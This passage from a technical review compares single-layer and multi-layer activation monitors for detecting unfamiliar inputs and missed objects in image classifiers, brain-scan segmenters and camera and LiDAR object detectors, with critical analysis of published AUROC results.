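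Zhang and colleagues planned a second version of the benchmark that would include object detection, segmentation and language, but researchers were still testing new monitors on v1.5 in 2026. Others have adapted the benchmark to particular fields. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions OpenOOD-VLM, an extension for models that link images and text. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans, and found that the methods that do best on everyday photographs are likely to be poor choices for medical images. The weak results of multi-layer monitors on CIFAR and ImageNet may therefore not carry over to medicine.

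### Brain scans

Lambert and colleagues found much stronger support for reading several layers in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*. Their networks outline brain tumours in 3D MRI scans rather than classify images, but the monitors work on the same principles. The test included 7,796 scans with 20 kinds of anomaly, from simulated patient movement to scans of the spine.

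They applied three single-layer methods to every convolutional layer and averaged each method's scores. The first method compares the singular values of a feature map, which describe how strongly it varies in its main directions, with those of familiar scans. The second compares the average features inside the predicted tumour, and the third uses a Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC for one of their six network designs, with a single layer and with all layers.

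| Kind of anomaly | Singular values | Tumour features | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts and attacks | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.89 → 0.92 |
| Wrong type of brain scan | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.86 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Other diseases or healthy brains | 0.59 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 0.98 | 0.28 → 0.58 |
| Other parts of the body | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| All scans | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.86 |

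Using all the layers raised the overall AUROC for all three methods. The gain held in all six network designs for the singular values and the Mahalanobis distance, and in five of six for the tumour features. Lambert and colleagues conclude that multi-layer monitors are more robust because a single layer's performance varies so much with the type of anomaly. But for ghosting, an artefact that repeats parts of the image, using all the layers lowered the AUROC of the singular-value method from 0.66 to 0.57.

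The test also included 74 scans of the same kind of tumour from another centre. The network outlined these tumours as accurately as those in its usual test scans, so a good monitor should treat these scans as normal and have an AUROC near 0.5. The singular-value method scored 0.56 with one layer but 0.84 with all layers, so the all-layer version would raise many false alarms if a new hospital started using the network.

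The same sensitivity may explain part of this method's large gain on other diseases, because those scans also came from other collections. It can't explain the gain for the tumour features, which had an AUROC of 0.48 on the scans from the other centre and 0.98 on other diseases.

Some of the improvement also came from detecting scans that the network handled well. Simulated patient movement only reduced the overlap between predicted and true tumours from 0.83 to 0.82. The singular-value method's AUROC on these scans rose from 0.66 to 0.97 when it used all layers, but most of the additional alarms would be false if the monitor were meant to catch errors.

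Lambert and colleagues used the single layers chosen in earlier papers, either the penultimate convolutional layer or the end of the encoder (the part of the network that compresses the scan). They did not search for the best layer for each method.

### Box monitors with convolutional layers

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test of adding layers in image classification. It extends the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues to convolutional layers, where a box around every activation would be enormous and react to small shifts of an object.

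For each channel, the monitor records the share of positions with a positive value, the minimum and the maximum, all computed before ReLU. A channel with the values −3, −1, 2 and 6 gives 0.5, −3 and 6. The monitor scales each layer's vector of minima, each layer's vector of maxima and the penultimate vector to length 1, then joins them with the shares into one vector.

Henzinger and colleagues warned that long vectors are hard to cluster. Yahiaoui and colleagues avoid this problem by clustering each class's training images using only the shares of positive values. They then draw boxes around all the summaries. They set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of training images in the class, so a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images gets 70 boxes.

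The original box monitor only accepts or rejects an input, but this one counts how many values lie outside each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count. Another version adds up how far the values fall outside their ranges. Either score can also be averaged over classes, weighted by the network's probability for each class. If the network gives class A a probability of 0.7 and class B 0.3, and their counts are 12 and 40, the averaged score is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 40 = 20.4.

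To test the effect of depth, Yahiaoui and colleagues started with the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 and added convolutional layers one at a time, beginning with the last. The table gives the AUROC for the simple count.

| Layers read | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.796 | 0.835 |
| Plus last convolutional layer | 0.903 | 0.929 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
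| Plus last two | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.775 | 0.880 |
| Plus last three | 0.908 | 0.952 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Plus last four | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.762 | 0.899 |

Extra layers helped considerably with far-OOD images, especially for CIFAR-100. On near-OOD images, they barely changed the result for CIFAR-10 and made it steadily worse for CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images have much the same small-scale patterns as familiar images, so the constraints added by earlier layers don't help separate the two.

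This test keeps the scoring method fixed, but every row includes the penultimate layer, so it doesn't test earlier layers alone. A monitor that read only the third-to-last convolutional layer might do as well on far-OOD images as one that read all the layers after it. Results also depend on how each layer is summarized. With the last two convolutional layers, using only the share of positive values gave the highest far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, 0.958, but reduced the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.721.

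### Adding extreme values to penultimate features

COMBOOD, the monitor by Rajasekaran and colleagues, uses a much cruder summary of the whole network. It records only the lowest and highest values in the entire feature map just before each activation layer, such as a ReLU. A network with 17 activation layers therefore gives 34 numbers, however many channels it has. The monitor transforms these numbers to make their distributions more symmetrical, then computes their Mahalanobis distance d from their average over the training images, without using class labels.

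It then adds this reading to a nearest-neighbour score at the penultimate layer. If r is the nearest-neighbour distance and n the number of features, the combined score is, apart from a constant,

−√n ln r − ½d²,

and a low value is suspicious. Rajasekaran and colleagues avoid choosing weights, but the formula still determines how much each part counts. With 512 features, a 10% increase in r lowers the score by about 2.2, as much as an increase of 4.3 in d².

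They also tested each part separately, which shows what the extreme values add to the penultimate layer:

| Familiar data, type of OOD | Extreme values only | Penultimate nearest neighbour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet, near | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
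| ImageNet, far | 0.882 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

On the CIFAR datasets, as with the box monitor, the combination helps most with far-OOD images and does worse than the penultimate layer alone on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. The far-OOD averages combine very different results. For CIFAR-100, adding extreme values raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.977 on house numbers and from 0.837 to 0.902 on textures, but lowered it from 0.824 to 0.777 on handwritten digits.

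Rajasekaran and colleagues got their ImageNet results on the first version of OpenOOD, which counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues later moved both to the far-OOD group and replaced them with harder near-OOD datasets. The gain of 0.006 on near-OOD images therefore doesn't show that the monitor would improve on the penultimate layer in the newer version.

### Do the gains survive strong baselines?

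Gul and colleagues report that their multi-layer prototypes improve AUROC by up to 4.41 percentage points. That gain is over NNGuide, which uses similarities to nearby training features, on a RegNet trained on ImageNet. The prototypes reached 0.894 and NNGuide 0.850. On the same network, ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values near the output, scored higher than both, at 0.929.

Their CIFAR results again differ sharply between near-OOD and far-OOD images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the prototypes had the highest AUROC of any method on house numbers (0.963). On CIFAR-10 images, they reached only 0.676, compared with 0.757 for softmax confidence.

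Averaging these two results makes the method look more reliable than it is, and the published average is also wrong. Gul and colleagues report 0.889, but the mean of 0.676 and 0.963 is 0.820. Some of the averages for competing methods have similar errors, and recalculating all the averages would move the prototypes from second place to fourth.

The box monitor performs better. With scores averaged over classes, its better version had the highest far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 among the methods Yahiaoui and colleagues compared. On CIFAR-100 it reached 0.887, against 0.829 for the best alternative. On ImageNet-1K it reached 0.951, behind 0.965 for SCALE, which rescales activations near the output. On near-OOD images it ranked first only on CIFAR-10, with 0.908 against 0.906 for the nearest-neighbour monitor.

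Much of the monitor's success on ImageNet comes from averaging over classes. For the count version on ImageNet-1K, averaging raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.918 to 0.951 and the near-OOD AUROC from 0.755 to 0.786. The only convolutional layer the monitor uses there is the last one, directly before the penultimate vector. The results don't include a penultimate-only version that also averages over classes, so they can't show how much the extra layer contributed.

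*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. Its monitor learns how the activations of familiar images change from one layer to the next. At each layer, it subtracts the average activations of the image's class. A small network then predicts the remainder at the next layer, and the monitor adds up the squared prediction errors, giving more weight to errors that are unusual for familiar images.

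This total, called the surprise, supplements an ordinary score at the final layer. The monitor predicts the surprise from the final-layer score, then adds 0.3 times any excess over that prediction to the score. Suppose both scores are on a standard scale, and a final-layer score of 1 normally goes with a surprise of 0.5. If the actual surprise is 2.5, the combined score is 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6.

De la Jara and colleagues tested this on 38 networks and the four OpenOOD datasets in the first table, for a total of 152 cases. The starting scores include a nearest-neighbour score and two refinements of the Mahalanobis distance, all at the final layer. They also include X-Mahalanobis, which already combines several layers. The table gives the average FPR95 before and after adding the surprise, and the number of cases that improved.

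| Starting score | Near-OOD FPR95 | Cases improved | Far-OOD FPR95 | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% → 40.8% | 101 | 24.8% → 19.2% | 141 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% → 38.0% | 119 | 24.1% → 13.7% | 151 |
| Nearest neighbour | 51.9% → 46.6% | 117 | 29.2% → 18.5% | 134 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2% → 45.5% | 74 | 22.4% → 18.6% | 121 |

These results are the best evidence that other layers can improve strong final-layer monitors, including on near-OOD images. The near-OOD gains are smaller, however, and nearly disappear when the starting score already uses several layers. De la Jara and colleagues report that the failures are concentrated in the hardest ImageNet tests.

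Part of the gain may come from combining two different scores. In a smaller comparison of 24 cases, adding the surprise to Mahalanobis++ reduced FPR95 by 3.40 percentage points. Adding Relative Mahalanobis, which reads only the final layer, reduced it by 3.12 points, while adding random scores gave no benefit. A second score at the same layer was therefore almost as useful as information from the rest of the network. But the surprise also provided information that Relative Mahalanobis did not, because adding it after Relative Mahalanobis reduced FPR95 by a further 2.71 points.

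### Changing the network

Adding the surprise to an existing score can help one network and hurt another. For a Swin-B transformer, it worsened the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 by 0.84 points on average but improved X-Mahalanobis's FPR95 by 3.30. For a ResNet-50, it improved all four starting scores on every dataset. Two transformers with the same number of blocks also benefited by very different amounts, so De la Jara and colleagues conclude that neither depth nor network family predicts the gain.

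Gul and colleagues' ImageNet results seem to vary even more, but their baselines raise doubts. One baseline, ReAct, had an AUROC of 0.929 on the RegNet but only 0.266 on the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.937 for ReAct with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, on three far-OOD datasets, two of which Gul and colleagues also used. The score of 0.266 could come from different network weights or an error in the setup, and either would make the prototypes' lead on the ResNet-50 hard to interpret.

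Yahiaoui and colleagues also tried their boxes on two transformers trained on ImageNet, using features from only the last block. Averaging the count over classes gave near-OOD AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.830, compared with 0.801 and 0.790 for the best existing methods they tested. So the box score can outperform strong alternatives without using several layers.

### Choosing layers without the test data

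A researcher who tries many combinations of layers on the test images and keeps the best will overstate how well that combination would work in use. De la Jara and colleagues reduce this risk by using the whole sequence of blocks, fixing the weight at 0.3 in advance, and fitting everything else on familiar images.

The studies of extreme values, prototypes and boxes are less strict. Rajasekaran and colleagues used the test sets to compare a range of values for a constant that stabilises the Mahalanobis distance. They then used a single value everywhere, which limits the advantage this could give. Gul and colleagues apparently chose equal layer weights using the same unfamiliar datasets as in their main results. Equal weights are a natural default, so this choice is also unlikely to explain much of the gain.

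Yahiaoui and colleagues considered the settings to have little effect, so they didn't use OpenOOD's validation images. But in their results, the far-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.835 to 0.900 depending on the number of layers. They used two convolutional layers for both CIFAR datasets even though three gave better far-OOD results, so they did not simply pick the best test result.

None of these studies chose the best single layer on validation images and then compared it with a multi-layer monitor that used the same score. Gul and colleagues came close when they found that prototypes from the last three stages beat prototypes from the penultimate layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, but they didn't test the other two stages alone. Guglielmo and Masana did include the best hidden layer, and it beat every way of merging all the layers, but they used the test labels to find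 it.

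## Which layers reveal that an object detector has missed something?

Two studies of object detectors that work from laser scans come closer to the comparison missing from studies of image classifiers, because they trained the same kind of monitor on single layers and on several layers together. Combining layers often helped, but the combination of all layers did not have the highest AUROC in either study. Studies of camera detectors usually compare combinations of layers with the last backbone layer or with other methods, so their gains are harder to interpret.

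A missed-object monitor has no box to examine, unlike a monitor that checks whether a detected object belongs to a known class.

### How a monitor learns from the detector's mistakes

Researchers train a detector on part of a labelled dataset and then freeze its weights. They run it on other labelled frames, save its activations and label a frame bad if the detector missed an object. They then train a small second network to predict this label from the activations.

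Keser and Knoll follow this procedure on KITTI, which has 7,481 labelled frames of driving in Karlsruhe. They train the detector on 60% of the frames, train the monitor on another 20% and test on the rest. The monitor gets its own frames because a detector tends to make fewer mistakes on the frames it was trained on, so those frames would provide few examples of failure, and perhaps unusual ones.

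Bad frames can be rare even in new data. With ten good frames for each bad one, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right in ten frames out of eleven. Keser and Knoll therefore weight each bad frame by the ratio of good to bad frames, which is ten in this example.

Earlier monitors used a different label. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023) called a frame bad if the detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell below 0.5. Average precision reflects both how many objects of one class the detector finds and how many of its boxes for that class are right, and mAP is the mean over classes.

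Suppose a frame shows ten vehicles and one pedestrian, and the detector finds the pedestrian and six of the vehicles, with no false boxes. The average precision is 1.0 for people and 0.6 for vehicles, so the mAP is 0.8 and the frame counts as good, even though the detector missed four vehicles. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, therefore switched to calling a frame bad if the detector misses even one object.

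### Why confidence scores fail

A detector gives a confidence score to each box it draws, so a missed object has no score. The scores of the other boxes can be misleading, which is why the highest score in a frame did worse than chance at revealing missed objects in the tests of TRIM.

Many detectors generate weak candidate boxes and discard those that score below a threshold, so an engineer might lower the threshold to miss fewer objects. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, examined this option with a traffic-sign detector. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 25% of Belgian signs in normal pictures, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Bringing the rates for rain and fog back to about 25% would have required accepting every candidate box, so no single threshold suited all three conditions.

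### Which layers the first camera monitors read

Rahman and colleagues noticed that a missed sign often still produces strong activations at its position. Their monitor searches one feature map, chosen by experiment, for strongly activated regions where the detector has reported nothing. It then classifies each region as a missed sign or something harmless.

This multi-layer monitor reads 33 feature maps from the detector's backbone, which share a 64 × 64 grid and have 4,640 channels in total. For each region, it takes the highest activation in every channel, and a small classifier labels the region from those 4,640 values. The monitor also shows where the missed sign is, unlike later monitors that give one result per frame.

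When the monitor was set to catch 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct on the Belgian pictures, compared with 89% in rain and 77% in fog. But the 80% counts only signs that left a region of strong activation, so the monitor may have caught a smaller share of all missed signs. Two baselines that classified the detector's rejected boxes did far worse, with 29% and 49% of their alarms correct in normal pictures. The baselines used image crops instead of activations and examined different candidate regions, so the comparison doesn't show which layers helped. Rahman and colleagues left the search for the best layers to future work.

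According to Yatbaz and colleagues, one of the group's later monitors took the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of a ResNet-50 and predicted whether the frame's mAP would fall too low. Another, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), predicts the mAP over a sliding window of frames, because the value for a single frame fluctuates and can cause needless alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues describe it as using several backbone layers.

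Yatbaz and colleagues began with the last backbone layer. Their 2023 monitor for FCOS, a fast camera detector, kept the layer's full feature map but removed weak activations before passing it to a ResNet-18. If four activations are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 and the monitor prunes the lowest 75%, only the 2.0 remains. The idea came from OOD researchers, who had argued that weak activations mostly confuse the detector. On BDD100K, a set of 100,000 American driving images, this processing cut the share of missed errors by 14%. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, 2024) reports a reduction of 9 to 17 percentage points on the same dataset compared with earlier methods.

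The traffic-sign monitor is a clear counterexample to Keser and Knoll's claim that multi-layer introspection was unexplored for camera detectors before their 2026 work. However, no one had tested how much the additional layers contributed.

### Weighting four backbone stages with attention

Keser and Knoll's monitor, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), reads all four stages of a ResNet-50 backbone. Global average pooling turns them into vectors of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. A learned matrix W_ℓ and offset b_ℓ for each stage then convert its vector f_ℓ to a common length:

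z_ℓ = LN(W_ℓ f_ℓ + b_ℓ).

LN stands for layer normalisation, which gives the numbers in each vector a standard mean and spread so that no stage dominates just because its activations are large.

LFA also has a learned summary vector that gathers information from the four stages. It computes a query q from the summary vector and a key k_ℓ from each stage. The weight of a stage is

α_ℓ = softmax(q · k_ℓ / √d),

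where d is the length of the query. If the four values inside the softmax were 0, 2, 1 and 1, the weights would be 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20, leaving aside a weight that the summary vector gives to itself. LFA mixes information from the stages in these proportions, and a small classifier turns the result into a verdict. The keys depend on the frame, so a stage can count for more in one frame than in another. A weighted sum with fixed weights, like the Mahalanobis ensemble of Lee and colleagues, can't do this.

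Keser and Knoll tested LFA with two detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while DETR uses a transformer to predict all the boxes together. The table gives the AUROC for detecting frames with a missed object.

| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Last backbone layer | Last layer, weak activations removed | LFA, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
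| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.716 |

LFA had the highest AUROC in all four cases, 0.02 to 0.05 above the last backbone layer. But on BDD100K, a monitor trained on confidence scores also beat the last-layer monitor with both detectors, and LFA led it by only 0.007 with DETR and 0.016 with Faster R-CNN. It seems confidence scores can be useful when a network is trained to relate them to missed objects. Removing weak activations, which had helped with FCOS, made the last-layer monitor slightly better in one case and worse in three.

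To find out what attention adds, Keser and Knoll replaced it with simpler rules on KITTI with Faster R-CNN:

| Monitor | AUROC | Share of bad frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| LFA with attention | 0.842 | 19.9% |
| Equal average of the four stages | 0.820 | 27.8% |
| Four stages joined into one vector | 0.821 | 27.5% |
| Last backbone layer only | 0.793 | 19.9% |

Averaging the stages alone gives 0.027 of the total gain of 0.049. The last layer alone missed the same share of errors as LFA, although Keser and Knoll conclude that attention is essential for missing fewer errors. The share missed depends on each monitor's threshold, so it is weak evidence about attention.

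The comparison with the last layer is also hard to interpret because Keser and Knoll describe the baseline in two ways. They first write that it applies global average pooling to the layer, and later that it processes the full feature map with a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million parameters, compared with 1.8 million for LFA. If the baseline uses pooling, the increase from 0.793 to 0.820 mostly reflects the additional stages. If it uses a ResNet-18, the monitors differ in size and type as well as in layers. They report that every monitor takes less than a millisecond, so the running times don't show which description is right.

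### When a higher AUROC comes with more missed errors

With DETR on KITTI, LFA had a better AUROC than the last layer but missed 21.0% of bad frames, while the last layer missed 6.0%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to how few bad frames such an accurate detector produces.

The paper's figures are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of bad frames caught. If F1 refers to bad frames, as it usually would, the last-layer monitor caught 94% of them and about 96% of its alarms were right. If only one frame in ten were bad, a monitor that accurate would have an AUROC above 0.93, but this one had 0.891. Its results are possible only if roughly 60% or more of the test frames were bad.

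A simpler explanation is that LFA had a stricter threshold for raising alarms. By the same calculation, about 98% of its alarms were correct, slightly more than for the last layer. The opposite happened with DETR on BDD100K, where LFA missed 13.2% of bad frames and the last layer missed 33.3%, but a smaller share of LFA's alarms were correct. An engineer would want to compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate.

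Faster R-CNN on KITTI allows a fairer comparison because both monitors missed 19.9% of bad frames. By the same calculation, about 62% of LFA's alarms were right, against 54% for the last-layer monitor. This supports using the additional stages, although the unclear baseline makes it uncertain how much of the improvement comes from them.

The attention weights are some evidence of which stages matter. On KITTI, the second stage received a weight of 0.50, and the third and fourth shared most of the rest. On BDD100K, the third stage received 0.67. The first stage received almost no weight on either dataset. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper features cope better with BDD100K's varied weather and lighting. But a large weight doesn't show that a stage would work well alone, and they didn't train a monitor on the second or third stage by itself.

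### Comparing the detector with a second network

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes KGFP, a monitor that predicts whether the camera detector YOLOv8 has missed a person. KGFP uses the activations of a second network alongside those of the detector. It reads three feature maps from the detector's neck, with grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 for small, medium and large objects. These maps don't correspond to the backbone stages that LFA reads.

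The second network is DINO, which learned general image features without labels and summarises a picture in 768 numbers. KGFP combines the detector's three maps, relates them to the DINO summary through attention, and converts both sources into vectors of 64 numbers. Training pulls the two vectors together for images in which the detector found everyone and pushes them apart for images in which it missed someone. A low cosine similarity between the vectors then triggers an alarm.

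On 2,693 ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs accepted by the KGFP monitor, with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 had found 84.5% of the people. If the monitor had rejected photographs at random, the figure would have stayed at about 64.3%.

KGFP reached an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.543 for a nearest-neighbour monitor and 0.525 for one based on Gram matrices. All the monitors read the same three maps, so the gap doesn't show that KGFP used better layers. KGFP was trained on labelled misses, while the other two were trained on photographs without missed people and flagged anything unusual. The large difference fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues that detecting a network's errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks.

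A network trained on DINO features and the same labels, without the detector's activations, raised the share of people found to only 69.1%, so the activations contribute a lot. But Zimmermann and colleagues don't report results for each of the three maps separately. Removing the attention between the maps lowered the share from 84.5% to 83.4%, but that version still used all three maps.

The monitor was much less useful on paintings, sketches and other unfamiliar styles. Across six such collections, the share of people found in accepted pictures averaged 34.2%, up from 29.1% without a monitor. For sketches, the nearest-neighbour monitor did better than KGFP (32.7% against 29.5%). Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that KGFP reaches 85% on both familiar and new kinds of picture, but their results contradict this.

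KGFP also has to run DINO on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to add significant delay and leave measuring it to future work.

### Testing single layers on laser scans

In 2024, Yatbaz and colleagues made the comparison missing from the camera studies. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, records its surroundings as a mostly empty cloud of points. The detectors in their study first convert the points into a grid seen from above, which a convolutional backbone can process like an image. Far fewer than 1% of the resulting activations were nonzero. Yatbaz and colleagues suspected that the last layer of such a network might not retain enough detail to reveal a missed object.

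They trained the same kind of monitor, a ResNet-18 followed by a small classifier, separately on data from three places in the detector: the processed input just before the backbone, a middle layer and the last backbone layer. A fourth monitor took all three as input. For this one, they shrank the two earlier feature maps to the grid of the last layer by averaging neighbouring positions, then stacked the channels of all three. They also tested the older method of reducing each channel to a few statistics.

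A frame counted as bad if any labelled object had no predicted box with an overlap above 0.7. The table gives each monitor's AUROC and time per frame on KITTI, excluding the time the detector took to produce its activations.

| What the monitor reads | KITTI | NuScenes | Processor time | Graphics card time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel statistics | 0.600 | 0.732 | not reported | not reported |
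| Processed input | 0.842 | 0.920 | 54.3 ms | 11.47 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 9.4 ms | 2.01 ms |
| Last backbone layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 5.0 ms | 1.80 ms |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.929 | 4.9 ms | 1.95 ms |

Reading all three places improved on the last layer by 0.027 on KITTI and 0.037 on NuScenes, a larger collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Reading the best single place gained more, 0.038 on KITTI with the processed input and 0.041 on NuScenes with the middle layer. On KITTI, the processed input did only slightly better than the middle layer, and Yatbaz and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

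The experiments used PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on NuScenes, so the change in the best layer could come from the data, the detector or chance.

The results do not quite isolate the effect of adding layers, because the combined monitor receives a shrunken copy of the processed input, while the monitor that uses only that input receives it at full resolution. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking it loses some information. A combined monitor that kept the full resolution might have beaten every single-layer monitor, but it would also have been slow. High resolution is why monitoring the processed input takes more than ten times as long as monitoring the last layer on an ordinary processor.

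Shrinking the maps makes the combined monitor about as fast as the last-layer monitor. It was slightly faster on the processor, but by less than the variation between measurements. It also needed less arithmetic than the middle-layer monitor, 2.6 billion operations per frame compared with 3.7 billion. On KITTI, an engineer could therefore choose the combined monitor over the middle-layer one and halve the processor time, with an AUROC only 0.006 lower.

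Yatbaz and colleagues also favour the combined monitor because its errors were more evenly balanced on NuScenes. It caught 86.3% of bad frames and accepted 86.5% of good ones. The middle-layer monitor caught more bad frames, 90.6%, but accepted only 79.5% of good ones. The combined monitor had a slightly higher average of the two rates, so it may be the better choice near the threshold that produced them, even though its AUROC was lower. On KITTI, the processed input had both the best average and the best AUROC.

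### Which missed objects count

The definition of a bad frame can affect the AUROC more than the choice of layer does. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) counted a missed object only if it was at least partly inside an ellipse on the ground that reached 30 metres ahead of the car, 20 metres behind and 10 metres to each side. Their monitor used the last backbone layer of the same two types of detector.

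With the whole scan as input, the AUROC was 0.835 on KITTI and 0.770 on NuScenes. In the study of all missed objects, the last layer reached 0.804 on KITTI and 0.892 on NuScenes. Under the narrower definition, the AUROC was therefore 0.03 higher on KITTI and 0.12 lower on NuScenes. The NuScenes drop was about three times the gap between the last and middle layers on that dataset.

Yatbaz and colleagues also tried removing all laser points outside the ellipse before computing the activations. This filtering raised the AUROC on NuScenes from 0.770 to 0.809 but lowered it on KITTI from 0.835 to 0.738. The method also requires a second pass through a copy of the backbone, because the detector still needs the full scan.

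The group returned to multi-layer monitoring in December 2025 with *Multi-layer self-assessment with filtering for 3D object detection in autonomous vehicles*, published in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology*. In their work on TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues describe this method as filtering by object to focus the monitor on missed objects. TRIM adopts the method's rule that one missed object makes a frame bad, but applies it only to a corridor ahead of the car.

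### Seven combinations of three layers

TRIM has the most complete comparison of layers for detecting missed objects. Its monitor takes features from CenterPoint's first backbone block, second backbone block and neck. It reduces every channel to five statistics, which gives 3,200 numbers per frame when it uses all three locations. A small network then looks for patterns over four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and predicts whether the detector has missed an object in the latest one.

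Yatbaz and colleagues trained this monitor on every combination of the three points. They trained each version with three random seeds and averaged the results on 150 NuScenes scenes.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of bad frames |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.661 | 83.8% |
| Second block | 0.694 | 80.5% |
| Neck | 0.637 | 89.8% |
| First and second blocks | 0.704 | 75.9% |
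| First block and neck | 0.667 | 84.9% |
| Second block and neck | 0.685 | 83.1% |
| All three | 0.692 | 82.7% |

The second block alone performed as well as all three points together. Adding the neck to the second block, or to both blocks, lowered the AUROC, even though the monitor could in principle have learned to ignore the neck. With more inputs and a limited number of bad frames, a network can learn chance patterns that don't recur in new scenes. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers matters more than their number.

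Compared with the second block alone, the first and second blocks together raised AUROC by 0.010 and cut false alarms by nearly five percentage points. This is the only one of the three comparisons in which a combination beat the best single layer, and the margin is narrow. The best pair's AUROC varied by only 0.003 between seeds, but that doesn't include variation from testing on different scenes. If all 6,019 test frames were independent, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.70 would be about 0.01. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring frames from one scene are similar, though comparing two monitors on the same frames removes some of it. The pair was also the best of seven combinations on the test scenes, so part of its lead may be luck.

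Reading several frames helped somewhat more than reading the additional block. With the first and second blocks, the AUROC rose from 0.686 for one frame to 0.704 for four. The monitor's final network took 0.107 milliseconds on a processor for one frame and 0.159 for four, excluding the calculation of the statistics, which took less than a millisecond on a graphics card. Using all three points, the monitor predicted a bad frame half a second ahead about as well as a current one, with an AUROC of 0.697. This may be partly because errors persist from one frame to the next.

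### Why the best layer changed between studies

Both laser-scan studies used CenterPoint on NuScenes, but they differ on its backbone layers. In the 2024 study, Yatbaz and colleagues describe this backbone as having two blocks, one fewer than PointPillars. They call the first block, which has 128 channels, the middle layer, and the second block is the last backbone layer. TRIM uses the same two blocks for its early and middle readings, because the neck comes after them.

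The first block scored higher than the second in the 2024 study (0.933 to 0.892) but lower in TRIM (0.661 to 0.694), possibly because the two monitors summarise layers differently. The 2024 monitor received a map of where each channel responded, while TRIM's statistics discard all positions. If an early layer is useful mainly because its fine grid preserves traces of small or distant objects, reducing each channel to five numbers would remove much of its advantage. The studies also defined bad frames differently, so the summaries may not explain the whole reversal.

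The last backbone layer was therefore a poor choice in the 2024 study but the best single layer in TRIM. Adding earlier layers to it raised the AUROC by 0.037 in the 2024 study and by 0.010 in TRIM. But in the 2024 study, using the first block alone raised the AUROC slightly more than combining the layers did. For camera detectors, a monitor on the second or third stage alone might likewise have achieved much of LFA's improvement over the last layer.

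## Which layers reveal that a detected object belongs to no known class?

A detector trained to detect twenty classes, including horses but not giraffes, may draw an accurate box around a giraffe and label it a horse. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a detector doing this with a confidence of 0.96. To catch such errors, a monitor must decide for each box whether the object inside belongs to any known class. Unlike a monitor for missed objects, it has a box marking the part of the image to examine.

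In the most complete comparison of layers so far, the last backbone stage revealed unknown objects much better than later layers did. It is unclear whether using several layers would work even better. This is hard to test with the usual benchmark, because a monitor can score well on it by recognising the style of a photograph instead of the object.

### How researchers test these monitors

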